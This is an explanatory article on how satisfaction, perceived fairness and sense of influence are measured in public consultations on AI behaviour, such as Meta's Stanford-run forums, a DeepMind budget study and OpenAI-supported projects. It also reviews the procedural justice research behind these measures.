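# Participant satisfaction, perceived fairness and sense of influence as measures of public input on AI behaviour

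## The three measures and how they are taken

Public input on AI behaviour means asking members of the public how AI systems ought to act, such as what a chatbot may say on contested subjects or when a program acting on someone's behalf should stop and check. Several AI companies have sponsored such exercises. Meta asked over 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States what principles chatbots should follow, according to its *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to gather about 1,000 people to draft a "constitution", a written set of principles for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*. In November 2025, a group of firms that included Meta, Microsoft and PayPal asked 503 people in India and the United States about AI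 agents, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*.

Meta's forums use a method developed by researchers at Stanford University. Participants meet online in small groups and work through a list of policy proposals. In the 2025 forum on AI wearables, which Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) described, software managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet people to talk and stepped in if anyone became uncivil. Each group then drew up questions for a panel of experts who disagreed with one another. Organisers of such events survey participants about both the proposals and the event itself. The answers about the event tend to be positive. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported that participants in every country rated Meta's chatbot forum at 8 out of 10 or above. Such a rating is harder to interpret than it looks, and what it shows about the process depends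 first on what the organisers asked.

The meaning of "outcome" also depends on what the process was for. In a consultative process, participants give advice that the sponsor is free to ignore, whereas in a deciding process their output is binding, as a jury's verdict is. The AI forums are consultative by their sponsors' own description. Meta wanted public feedback to "complement" what it hears from experts, academics and others, and the later forum on AI agents collected "considered feedback". In a consultation, "outcome" can mean either the group's recommendation or what the company later does, which may take months to appear. Someone who fills in a form at the end of the event can judge only the recommendation.

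### The questions themselves

Satisfaction is how pleased a participant is with the process and, separately, with the outcome, since a person can enjoy a discussion but dislike its result. Perceived fairness is a participant's judgement that the procedure was consistent, unbiased and open to their views. Sense of influence is a participant's belief that their contribution affected the result or will affect it. All three are self-reports, taken from participants' own answers rather than from a test, a record of what happened or an observer's coding.

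*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used one questionnaire to measure satisfaction, perceived fairness and sense of influence. In the study, 746 people in the United States took part in three procedures for dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. In one, the participant debated the budget with several AI agents. In another, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then represented them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone. After each procedure, participants answered the following questions, among others.

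| Wording | Answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| "I am satisfied with the outcome (i.e., how the budget was allocated)." | 1–7, disagree to agree | Satisfaction with outcome |
| "I am satisfied with the [process name] process" | 1–7, disagree to agree | Satisfaction with process |
| "I would recommend the [process name] process to a friend." | 1–7, disagree to agree | Satisfaction with process |
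| "The [process name] process works the way I want it to work." | 1–7, disagree to agree | Satisfaction with process |
| "The [process name] process is wonderful." | 1–7, disagree to agree | Satisfaction with process |
| "The [process name] process is pleasant to use." | 1–7, disagree to agree | Satisfaction with process |
| "Have you had influence over the outcome arrived at by the [process name] process?" | 1–5, small to large extent | Sense of influence, scored as fairness |
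| "Has the [process name] process been applied consistently?" | 1–5, small to large extent | Perceived fairness |
| "Has the [process name] process been free of bias?" | 1–5, small to large extent | Perceived fairness |
| "Has the [process name] process been based on accurate information?" | 1–5, small to large extent | Perceived fairness |
| "Has the [process name] process upheld ethical and moral standards?" | 1–5, small to large extent | Perceived fairness |

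The process items include the odd question of whether a way of dividing a safety budget is "wonderful" because they come from a product questionnaire, Arnold Lund's USE (2001). USE measures how useful and easy to use people find software, hardware and services, and how satisfied they are with them. Lund's satisfaction scale has seven items, and the DeepMind team kept five, leaving out "It is fun to use" and "I feel I need to have it." The original publication gave little evidence that the scale works. HRI Scale Database's *USE Questionnaire* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of rating scales, gives that publication three of thirteen points for good practice and reports no test of reliability or validity in it. The items may still be good, but their use in Lund's questionnaire is little reason to trust them for judging a way of making policy.

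The same participants also rated how much they liked each process on a 7-point scale while it was running, and at the end they rated their satisfaction with all three on a 10-point slider. The gap between having an agent speak for you and leaving everything to the single AI depended heavily on the question. It was 0.08 standard deviations on the rating taken during the process, 0.26 on the USE items and 0.33 on the slider. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely answers spread, and researchers use it to compare results from different scales.) Anyone reporting that one process "satisfied people more" should therefore state when the organisers asked and how they worded the question.

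### Colquitt's scale, and the influence question inside it

The five fairness items come from a scale that the organisational psychologist Jason Colquitt published in 2001 to measure organisational justice, which is how fairly people feel an organisation treats them. The scale has four parts: distributive justice (the fairness of outcomes), procedural justice (the fairness of how decisions are made), interpersonal justice (respectful treatment) and informational justice (honest explanation). Anthis and colleagues used five of the seven procedural items and dropped the two on whether people could express their views and whether they could appeal the result. The first of these measures voice, the opportunity to state one's views whether or not doing so changes anything. Voice is the one thing a consultation is certain to offer, so leaving it out makes the questionnaire less useful for a public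 forum.

None of the five remaining items contains the word "fair". Researchers infer perceived fairness from the total of answers about consistency, bias, accuracy, ethics and influence. In the DeepMind paper, this total appears in the abstract as "fairness" and in the introduction as a rating of how "ethical" the processes were. Both labels are defensible, but they give readers different ideas of what participants endorsed.

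Averaging creates a bigger problem, because sense of influence is only one of the five items and carries a fifth of the weight. A participant who gives 5 to consistency, freedom from bias, accuracy and ethics, and 1 to influence, has an average of 4.2 out of 5. Most readers would take that for a strong endorsement, even though she gave influence the lowest possible score. Similarly, if participants in one process rate their influence two points higher than participants in another, and all other ratings are the same, the composites differ by only 0.4. The composite is therefore close to useless for claims about influence, and organisers who have asked about influence should publish those answers separately.

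There is tentative evidence that answers of this type form a separate group. In *A step toward a common measure of organizational justice*, Maharee-Lawler, Rodwell and Noblet (2010) gave Colquitt's scale to people in a public sector setting and ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people answer similarly. They found the four expected groups and signs of a fifth, which they named "procedural-voice" justice, but they wanted more representative samples before anyone relied on it.

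The answer scale runs from "to a small extent" to "to a large extent" and has no option for "not at all". A participant who believes she had no influence must therefore tick the same 1 as someone who believes she had a little. Colquitt (2015) pointed out that scales in this field, including his own, tend to measure only how far an organisation followed the rules of fairness, not how far it broke them. Someone who thought the organisers had rigged the discussion could say only that it was free of bias to a small extent.

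### Influence, actual influence and political efficacy

Sense of influence is easy to confuse with actual influence, which is the difference a participant's contribution made to the result. A questionnaire cannot measure actual influence; that requires a comparison with the record. Anthis and colleagues made such a comparison in a separate set of experiments, in which language models played invented members of the public. Each persona stated its preferred budget beforehand, and the researchers compared it with the budget the group chose. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the two budgets. If a persona wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 25 for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, half their sum is 20, and the score is 80. A high score can still mislead, because someone who wanted what everybody else wanted will match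 the result without having influenced it. The team therefore also scored each persona against budgets from groups it had never joined. The amount by which the first score exceeds the second is a fair estimate of the effect of taking part.

In a consultation, the sense of influence is partly a prediction. The DeepMind participants could see the finished budget before they answered, but a member of a company forum who says her views will make a difference is predicting what the company will do. People seem to be too optimistic when they predict this. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, found that having a voice in a process leads people to think they will get what they want. Being invited to speak can therefore produce some of the sense of influence that a survey measures.

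Political efficacy is a related concept from political science with a much longer history, and reports on public participation sometimes use the term loosely. It is a person's general feeling that political change is possible and that citizens can help bring it about. It has two kinds, internal and external. *An English-Language Adaptation and Validation of the Political Efficacy Short Scale (PESS)*, by Groskurth, Nießen and colleagues, defines internal efficacy as the belief in one's own political effectiveness, which roughly means feeling able to take part competently. External efficacy is the belief that the political system responds to citizens' concerns.

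For internal efficacy, the European Social Survey's *ESS Round 8 Question Design Template* (2023) has respondents rate how able they are "to take an active role in a group involved with political issues" and how confident they are in their own ability to participate in politics. For external efficacy, they rate how much the political system in their country "allows people like you to have a say in what the government does". None of these questions is about a particular meeting or a company, so they measure something different from sense of influence. External efficacy tends to accompany trust in the government and approval of it, while internal efficacy tends to accompany political interest, knowledge and participation.

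Suppose a participant leaves an AI forum more confident in debate, no more hopeful about her government, and convinced that the company will adopt her group's proposal. Her internal efficacy has risen, her external efficacy hasn't changed, and her sense of influence is high but may be mistaken. If the organiser announced that the forum "increased participants' efficacy", that would be true of her, but readers could easily take it to mean that the company had listened.

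### From answers to a headline

Suppose 100 participants answer a question on a 1 to 5 scale. Ten choose 2, fifteen choose 3, forty-five choose 4 and thirty choose 5. The organiser can report that 75% agree, counting the 4s and 5s. The organiser can also report the mean:

(10 × 2 + 15 × 3 + 45 × 4 + 30 × 5) ÷ 100 = 3.95

Or, to match surveys that use a 0 to 10 scale, the organiser can convert the mean:

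(3.95 − 1) ÷ 4 × 10 ≈ 7.4

Simply doubling the mean gives 7.9, which is too flattering, because the original scale starts at 1 and not at 0.

All of these except the last are honest, but each leaves something out. "75% agree" doesn't show whether the other quarter were neutral or disagreed. If twenty-five people had chosen 1 and seventy-five had chosen 4, the percentage would be the same, but the mean would fall to 3.25, or 5.6 on the ten-point scale. The percentage can also miss an improvement. If the organisers ran a better process next time and twenty people moved from 4 to 5, the share who agree would still be 75%, but the mean would rise to 4.15. That is a gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation, no smaller than several of the differences in the DeepMind study. Publishing the count for every answer is an easy remedy.

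Conversion also has limits. A 4 on an agreement scale means that the person agrees, but on Colquitt's scale it means that something happened to a fairly large extent, so calling it "agreement" misstates the person's answer. The 8 out of 10 from Meta's forum rated how valuable attendees found the event, which is related to satisfaction but not the same, and is not a measure of fairness or influence.

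### Validity and the ceiling effect

Validity is the degree to which a measure supports a particular conclusion drawn from it, so the same item can be valid for one purpose and worthless for another. Responses to "The process is pleasant to use" are decent evidence about whether people would come back, but very poor evidence about whether the briefing materials were balanced.

One test of validity is whether an item measures the intended concept at all. This depends largely on what a participant can know. She knows best whether she found the discussion pleasant. But she can hardly judge whether the organisers applied the procedure consistently if she saw only her own group, and she can judge the accuracy of the information only if she already knew the subject. Her answers to those questions may be useful as impressions, but they do not establish consistency or accuracy. Answers can also reflect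 something other than the intended concept. In the DeepMind study, people who scored high on social desirability, the tendency to present oneself in a good light, were more satisfied with every process.

A second test is whether the measure gives different results for different processes. Company forums usually cannot apply this test because they hold a single event and collect a single rating, which leaves nothing to compare. Anthis and colleagues could apply it because every participant went through all three processes in random order. Participants rated the single AI differently from the other two processes, but this does not establish that the ratings differed for the right reasons.

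The remaining test is whether the measure predicts anything else, such as whether people accept a decision they dislike, or whether an independent observer also thinks the process went well. A rating that predicts nothing else may still sincerely reflect how a participant felt at the time. The efficacy scales have stronger evidence behind them than the satisfaction items on all these tests. Groskurth and colleagues checked the reliability and validity of their four questions in Britain against the German original and found that scores from the two countries were comparable.

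High ratings make the second test harder to pass because of the ceiling effect: when answers bunch at the top of a scale, a good process and a very good one receive nearly the same score. The same problem occurs in consumer product testing. Wiklund and colleagues, quoted by the consultancy Userfocus, reported in 1992 that participants rated a product generously even when the people running the sessions encouraged criticism. They guessed that giving a low rating felt like admitting incompetence or being rude to the person running the session. Participants whom a company has invited to help shape its AI have similar reasons to rate the process generously.

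In an early experiment by the DeepMind team, simulated personas gave ratings close to the maximum. Groups of AI agents wrote rules for governing swarms of other AI agents, and each persona then rated from 1 to 5 how well the rules represented its perspective. The average was 4.65, which leaves a better method at most 0.35 of a point to gain. Personas gave 3.97 to rules from groups they had no part in, so a score of about 4 out of 5 could look like success even when the people giving it had contributed nothing. Real participants may be harder to please than personas. The researchers responded by switching to a task in which groups divided a fixed budget, where more for one priority means less for another, so that personas could be dissatisfied with the result.

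### Perceived and normative legitimacy

Sponsors usually care about satisfaction as a way to show that the resulting norms are legitimate, a word with two senses. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision or decision-maker deserves acceptance, which a well-designed survey can measure. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision or decision-maker does deserve acceptance, judged by some moral or political standard. Establishing it requires a standard and an argument that the process met it.

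Deliberative democracy supplies one such standard. It holds that collective decisions are legitimate when they rest on an exchange of reasons, in which what the philosopher Jürgen Habermas called the "unforced force of the better argument" prevails over bargaining power. Critics of the tradition have long observed that actual discussions favour speakers who already have status and information. Participants may not notice this, and those who benefit have little reason to object. A meeting can therefore fall short of the deliberative standard and still get excellent fairness ratings. Participants can also give a scrupulous procedure poor ratings because they hate the result.

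The gap between seeming fair and being fair is easiest to see where fairness has an exact definition. Economists and computer scientists who study how to divide goods call a division envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. This is often impossible with items that cannot be split, so theorists have proposed weaker versions. One requires only that envy would disappear if you ignored a single item in the other person's share, while another allows the organiser to remove envy by hiding a few items. Hosseini (2024), in *The Fairness Fair*, describes an experiment in which people judged the divisions with hidden items to be fairer because they could not see everything the others had received. The experiment used small, stylised cases, and Hosseini is cautious about generalising from it.

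## What participants in AI consultations have reported

Most published ratings of AI consultations come from Meta's forums with Stanford or from research that OpenAI supported through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. The ratings that organisers published were high. None of these processes bound a company to do anything. The organisers asked about different things on different scales, so this section describes each process separately before looking for a pattern.

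### The chatbot forum of October 2023

Meta's largest AI forum was about chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on its 1,545 participants, 336 to 414 from each of the four countries. The polling firm YouGov recruited them from its online panels, which people join by choice. It interviewed about 16,000 panel members, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of those, and 39% attended. Over a weekend, the participants discussed 38 proposals, including whether a chatbot may draw on a user's past conversations and whether users may have romantic relationships with one.

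Only a few questions covered the event itself. Participants rated the value of the small group discussions, the briefing materials, the plenary sessions with experts, and the event as a whole on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant "extremely valuable". The small groups scored above 8 in every country. Brazilians gave the highest ratings, mostly 8 or above. Chang and colleagues singled out Brazil for this, so some parts of the event probably scored below 8 elsewhere, and the headline of "8 out of 10 and above" does not necessarily apply to the briefing materials or the plenaries.

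The Behavioral Insights Team, a research consultancy that helped design and run the forum, examined a sample of the discussions for reasons why participants found the weekend valuable. It found that participants thought the forum was good at raising awareness of the ethics of generative AI, and that they praised the quality of the discussion and the experts. One Brazilian said that it "helped me to reflect a lot on an important topic". Towards the end, participants urged technology companies to keep holding such events and to be more open. This is weak evidence, because the consultancy gave no figures and was describing the reception of its own work. But the reasons it reported are mostly about learning, which suggests that participants who gave a score of 8 were rating how much they had learned more than whether they expected Meta to listen to them.

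One of Chang and colleagues' charts covers participants' ratings of "various aspects of the event and Meta", so the organisers did ask something about the sponsor. Chang and colleagues did not discuss the answers or print the questions beside the chart, so it is unclear whether participants were asked if Meta would listen. Their discussion of the evaluations also does not report whether participants thought the procedure was fair or expected it to change anything.

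The forum had a control group of 1,108 people who answered the opinion surveys but did not deliberate. Comparing them with the participants shows whether deliberation changed people's views on chatbots. It can't show whether the forum was better than another way of consulting the public, because the control group had no event to rate. To test that, the organisers would have needed a second kind of event, such as one with the same briefing but no small groups, or one whose recommendations Meta had agreed to adopt.

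The organisers have drawn firmer conclusions from ratings like these. Alice Siu, associate director of the Deliberative Democracy Lab, said that high ratings "affirm the forum's success in making complex discussions accessible and relevant", according to Stanford CDDRL, which houses the lab. A rating of "valuable" reasonably supports "relevant" but is weaker evidence for "accessible", since people can value a discussion that they only half followed. After the 2023 forum, fewer than half the participants in every country could say what kind of data language models train on.

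### What Meta said it would do with the advice

Participants' expectations of influence depend partly on what the sponsor has told them, and Meta has promised fairly little. It says the forums "inform" its product and policy decisions, that public input may take time to have an effect, and that it will publish updates. Its example of influence comes from a forum on the metaverse, its name for shared virtual worlds. Meta says this forum played "a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to people who build public worlds on its Horizon platform. The claim is specific, but it is Meta's own account, and the forum was not about AI chatbots or agents.

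Meta stressed that other companies, researchers and governments could also use the results of the chatbot forum. Democracy Technologies quoted a Meta representative who called the commitment to democratic input "very real" but said the company was still working out how best to bring that input into its system. A participant who heard the full statement would have had little basis for predicting what Meta would do.

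In Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta and Stanford promised to disclose more about how Meta was using the results. The lab would also hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them about the findings and Meta's response. This is an improvement because participants who have heard what Meta did can judge their influence instead of guessing at it. The calls would also be an easy opportunity to ask them how much influence they think they had.

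### The forums on AI agents

That forum, held in October 2024, dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. It had 887 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports a control group of 1,033. The lab's researchers asked participants about 19 proposals, on questions such as how much of a user's past behaviour an agent should remember.

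Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants "rated the forum highly" and felt that it had exposed them to alternative perspectives. This summary gives no figure, so "highly" could mean 7 or 9.5. It also doesn't separate the ratings by country, and they may well have differed. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab later reported that the share of Nigerian participants who saw AI as having a positive impact on their lives rose by 11.5 percentage points over the forum, while among South Africans it rose by only 1.1. It would be useful to know whether South Africans rated the forum as highly as Nigerians did.

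Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, a page that the company updated in March 2026, reports that participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, as long as users have control. They also preferred agents tailored to their region over standardised ones. Meta called the findings "a helpful perspective" but did not name a product or policy that it had changed because of them.

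The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 had more sponsors. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Oracle and DoorDash alongside Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. Outside organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial uses, but less so if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

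The organisers had announced goals that a survey could have measured. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* said the forum would improve "product market fit" and "help build trust and legitimacy with users". When the results came out, James Fishkin, the lab's director, said that involving the public was "building trust". The obvious evidence would be participants' ratings of their trust in the six companies before and after the event. Fishkin's remark is better read as a hope than a finding for now, because neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's summary includes such ratings, or any rating of the event itself. Stanford offers a full briefing on request.

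### The AI wearables forum

Meta held another forum in November 2025, on AI glasses and other wearables. Stanford's two reports on it contain the most informative ratings of the series, because one of the questions got an unflattering answer. The American report covers 319 people and the Indian one, by Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), covers 261. (Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* gives slightly lower numbers, 300 and 250.)

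| Participants' answer | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| The event as a whole was valuable | 87% | 93.3% |
| The platform gave everyone the opportunity to take part | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| I learned a lot about people very different from me | A majority | 91.4% |
| The platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions" | 20% | 50.9% |

The "platform" is the software that ran the small groups. Half of the Indian participants thought that it sometimes tried to sway them, and yet nearly all of them found the event valuable. These have to be largely the same people. If 93.3% gave one answer and 50.9% gave the other, the overlap is at least

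93.3 + 50.9 − 100 = 44.2%

or about 115 of the 261. So a participant can suspect the process of steering her and still rate it highly. An organiser who published only the 93.3% would be hiding something important, and it is to Stanford's credit that the lab published both.

There are two more innocent explanations for the 50.9%. One is the wording. Stanford's software is supposed to make groups consider the arguments on both sides. If it prompted a participant to think about the opposing case just after she had made up her mind, she could reasonably call that an attempt to influence her opinion.

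The other is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey puts forward. The Indian answers on AI glasses show signs of it. After deliberating, 81.2% supported the proposal that glasses should capture content only when the user specifically directs them to, and 39.4% supported the proposal that glasses should decide without the user's involvement. (The text of the report gives the second figure as 29.4%, but the column in its table adds up only with 39.4%.) These figures total 120.6%, so at least a fifth of participants supported both proposals. In the United States the minimum overlap is 1.5%. Participants also considered five answers to who should decide how people use AI glasses in public, including that there should be no rules at all. The average Indian participant supported 2.9 of the five and the average American 1.7.

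A person can partly favour two conflicting proposals, so this doesn't prove acquiescence, but it makes it likely that Indian participants gave favourable answers more readily. If they did, the 93.3% is probably inflated too, since people who agree too easily that the platform influenced them probably also agree too easily that the event was valuable. Either many participants noticed some steering, or the favourable ratings are inflated, or both. Readier agreement would also make the gap between 87% and 93.3% poor evidence that the forum went better in India.

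The American figures are more reassuring in one respect, because participants' high ratings of the event can't have been just a by-product of enthusiasm for the sponsor's technology. Although only 47.2% of participants thought after the forum that AI had a positive impact on their lives, 87% found the event valuable.

Neither report's discussion of the ratings includes a result on whether participants expected Meta to act on their views. The closest item, on whether everyone had the opportunity to take part, measures voice. The lab described the benefit for companies as "an opportunity to ensure AI advancements remain human-centered", which leaves companies free not to act on what participants said.

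It is also impossible to tell whether participants' ratings of Meta's forums are rising or falling. American participants rated the event as a whole in both 2023 and 2025, but the 2023 results are scores out of 10 and the 2025 results are percentages, which can't be compared without the full count of answers.

### Guidelines written through collective dialogues

One project in OpenAI's programme asked more directly about the use of people's contributions. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) had Americans develop guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Participants typed answers to questions on a website called Remesh and then voted on one another's answers, without ever speaking to each other.

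The team ran the process three times, once for each subject. First, 250 or 300 people learned about the issue and gave their views. The team picked the answers with support across demographic groups and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn them into draft clauses. Experts revised the draft, and another 250 or 300 people then commented on it and gave reasons for and against it. Finally, about 1,000 people read the finished policy and voted on it. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the final policies. Each run took around two weeks and cost about $10,000, and participants earned $12 to $15 an hour.

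At the end of each dialogue, participants answered three questions on an agree–disagree scale. The table shows the percentage who agreed.

| | Giving views | Commenting on the draft | Voting on the final policy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experience was enjoyable or meaningful | 85 | 87 | 89 | 87 |
| I trust the process | 69 | 76 | 82 | 75 |
| My contributions will be used appropriately | 78 | 77 | 82 | 79 |

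The overall column is close to an unweighted average of the three stages, although the voting stage had more than three times as many people as either of the others. Weighting by the number of people recruited would raise trust to about 79% and change the other two figures by about a point.

Trust was lowest among the people who gave their views at the start, although they had the most room to shape the policy because their answers became the draft. It was highest among those who voted at the end, when the text was already finished. If trust depended mainly on influence, the order should have been the reverse. One simple explanation is that voters could see a finished policy that most of them liked, while people at the start had to take the later steps on faith. The stages of the process also differed in too many other ways to count as an experiment on influence. Still, the pattern is a reason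 not to treat trust in a process as a sign that it gave people power.

The share of participants who expected their contributions to be used appropriately, 79%, is the closest measure of a sense of influence in any of these consultations, but it is not very close. A participant might think that the appropriate use of her suggestion was to weigh it against better ones and drop it. She was also judging the researchers, who were handling her answers, and may have had no opinion on whether OpenAI would adopt the guidelines. Konya and colleagues described the work as a proof of concept that AI companies could use, which does not commit any company to using it. Just before asking the three questions, they explained the aim of the whole process and how the dialogue fitted into it. Participants needed this explanation to understand what they were rating, but it meant that they gave their ratings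 with the organisers' description fresh in their minds.

Konya and colleagues reported that the people running the process chose, out of participants' view, which clauses went into the first draft, which experts to consult and which edits to make in response to comments. The team acknowledged that a biased or ignorant facilitator could damage the legitimacy of the result. It also had no objective measure of whether the policies were any good. The questionnaire did not cover fairness or whether a person's contribution had changed the text, and participants had no rival process to rate.

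### The moral graph

Another team supported by OpenAI's programme did compare its process with an alternative. Its method, moral graph elicitation, collects people's values and arranges them by which ones participants consider wiser. The team tested it on 500 Americans, selected to match the US population by age, sex and political affiliation.

Each participant starts by picking one of three hard questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what a good answer should pay attention to and summarizes the result on a "values card", which the participant can edit. GPT-4 also writes short stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and participants read them and vote on whether that person has become wiser. When a majority says yes, the team draws an arrow from the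 old value to the new one. Together, these arrows form the moral graph, which had 85 values and 100 arrows in the test. The median participant finished in 15 minutes.

Afterwards the team showed participants where their own value had ended up, next to one value that others had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise. It asked whether this position was fair, and 89% said it was. This is a judgement about the outcome more than the procedure. The result is fairly impressive because participants could see a value ranked above their own, although seeing another ranked below it made their position easier to accept. They saw only two neighbours out of 85 values, so they could judge whether their own value's place looked reasonable but not whether the whole graph was fair.

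About 70% of participants also said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. They had never met one another, and much of what they knew about each other came from cards and stories that GPT-4 had written. The team acknowledged that a convincing story might sway people and that the size of this effect was still unknown.

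For comparison, the team ran two deliberations on Polis, a website where participants vote on each other's short statements. One repeated the procedure that Anthropic used for its public constitution, and the other used the abortion question. The team recruited a separate sample for each, meant to be equivalent to the first. Moral graph elicitation got higher ratings on every question that the team considered relevant to legitimacy, including whether participants trusted the process and whether the values they submitted expressed what they cared about.

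This comparison is better evidence than a single high rating, but it doesn't show why the moral graph did better. A personal interview with a chatbot is very different from voting on a list of statements, and participants may simply have enjoyed the attention. The team was also testing its own method against someone else's. The 89% figure isn't part of the comparison, because Polis doesn't give each participant's value a position to judge. The ratings of Anthropic's procedure come from new participants, not from the roughly 1,000 people who helped write Anthropic's constitution.

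The team listed several parts of legitimacy that it had not tried to measure. It did not ask whether people thought it had consulted the right group. It collected opinions only about the graph, not about how an AI model trained on it would behave or affect society. No such model was ready at the time, so participants approved of a map of values before anyone could tell them what an AI company would do with it.

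### The pattern across the record

The table compares the processes. Its last column lists matters on which the organisers' published discussion includes no result, though the organisers may have asked about some of them.

| Process and sponsor | Participants | What would happen to the results | What participants rated | Ratings | No result on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot forum, 2023 (Meta) | 1,545 in four countries | "Inform" products and policies | Value of four parts of the event | Small groups above 8 out of 10 | Fairness, influence |
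| AI agents forum, 2024 (Meta) | 887 in five countries | The same, with more disclosure and calls to participants | The forum in general, exposure to other views | "Highly", without figures | Fairness, influence |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 (six companies) | 503 in two countries | Help companies understand what people want | Nothing in the public summaries | None | Value, fairness, influence, trust in the companies |
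| Wearables forum, 2025 (Meta) | 580 in two countries | "Inform" products and policies | Value, chance to take part, learning, attempts to influence opinions | 87% and 93.3% found it valuable | Influence on Meta, fairness overall |
| Collective dialogues, 2023 (OpenAI programme) | About 1,500 in each of three runs | Proof of concept for AI companies | Enjoyment or meaning, trust, appropriate use of contributions | 87%, 75%, 79% | Fairness, effect on the policy |
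| Moral graph (OpenAI programme) | 500 Americans | Possible basis for training a model | Fair position, trust, learning, respect | 89% found their position fair | Whether the right people took part, the behaviour of a trained model |

Five of the six processes have published participant ratings. All five sets were favourable, and in all five processes the public only advised. The headline percentages run from 75% to just over 93%. None of the organisers reported whether participants thought they had changed the result or that the sponsor would act on it. Of these organisers, only the moral graph team gave a rival process to a separate group and compared the ratings. The Google DeepMind study by Anthis and colleagues reported perceived influence and compared ratings between separate groups, but it was an experiment on methods, not a company's consultation about its products.

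These results fit two explanations equally well. Participants may not much mind whether they have power, as long as someone consults them politely and teaches them something. Or they may have rated the events highly because they expected the company to follow their advice, and would feel cheated if it didn't. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask about influence directly or vary how much of it people have. Sponsors and organisers may also be publishing selectively, since they control most of these figures and have little reason to publicise a bad one. Stanford's question about attempts to influence opinions is a welcome exception, and it produced the least favourable figure in the table.

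## The case that participants' judgements are evidence of legitimacy

The idea that people value a respectful hearing even when it gives them no power comes from research on procedural justice (the fairness of how decisions are made), which long predates AI consultations. Psychologists in this tradition would expect participants to rate an advisory forum highly, and they wouldn't treat the ratings as a mistake. They hold that people accept decisions largely because the procedure seemed fair. If so, asking participants whether the procedure was fair is a sensible way to find out whether they see the decision as legitimate.

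### Two accounts of why people want a say

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began this research with *Procedural Justice* (1975), a book about legal disputes. They distinguished two kinds of control that the parties to a dispute can have. Tyler's *What is procedural justice* (1988) describes process control as control over the opportunity to present evidence, and decision control as control over the final decision. MacCoun's *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005) sets out the main ways legal procedures combine the two.

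| Procedure | Who controls the evidence and arguments | Who controls the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The parties | The parties |
| Mediation | The parties and a mediator | The parties |
| Adversarial trial | The parties | A third party |
| Pure inquisitorial procedure | A third party | A third party |

Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine various disputes and ways of resolving them, described without words such as "judge" or "lawyer". A strong majority thought the adversarial procedure was the fairest. They were willing to let a third party decide as long as they could present their own case. Thibaut and Walker argued that people value a say because it might get them a better result, since presenting a good case is the only way left to get one when a third party decides.

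Thibaut and Walker's model seems to suit AI consultations, where participants speak and the company decides. But the third party in their procedures is neutral, whereas a company that decides how its own chatbot may behave is more like a party judging its own case. Participants in a company forum also lack full process control. They choose questions for the experts, but the organisers choose the proposals and briefing materials.

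The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a rival account in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). On this "group-value" account, people depend on groups that could neglect or expel them, so they judge where they stand partly by how authorities treat them. Being heard matters because it shows respect. Tyler and Lind later listed three things that people look for: a neutral procedure, a trustworthy authority, and signs of their own standing, such as politeness. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) wrote that people see a procedure as fair if it signals, openly or symbolically, that they are full members of the group that runs it.

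Decent evidence supports this. MacCoun reviewed studies in which fair treatment had a stronger effect on people who identified with the group or felt included in it. The effect was weaker among people who identified strongly with a minority and only weakly with the wider society.

The same evidence raises an awkward question for AI companies about which group people feel they belong to when they take part in a company's forum. Most people care about their standing as citizens of their country, but it is less obvious that they care about their standing with Meta. Participants may take an invitation as recognition from society at large, especially when a university runs the event, but someone would have to test that.

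### Voice that comes too late to matter

The two accounts differ on whether a say that comes too late to change anything should still make a procedure seem fairer. It should if people value a say as a sign of respect, but not if they value it only for what it might win.

Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). An experimenter gave students a work task and set a goal for how much each had to do. Some students gave their views before the experimenter set the goal. Others gave them only afterwards, when nothing they said could change it. The rest had no chance to give any.

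Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke. The researchers also asked how much control the students felt they had. Feeling in control explained only part of the rise in perceived fairness from having a voice.

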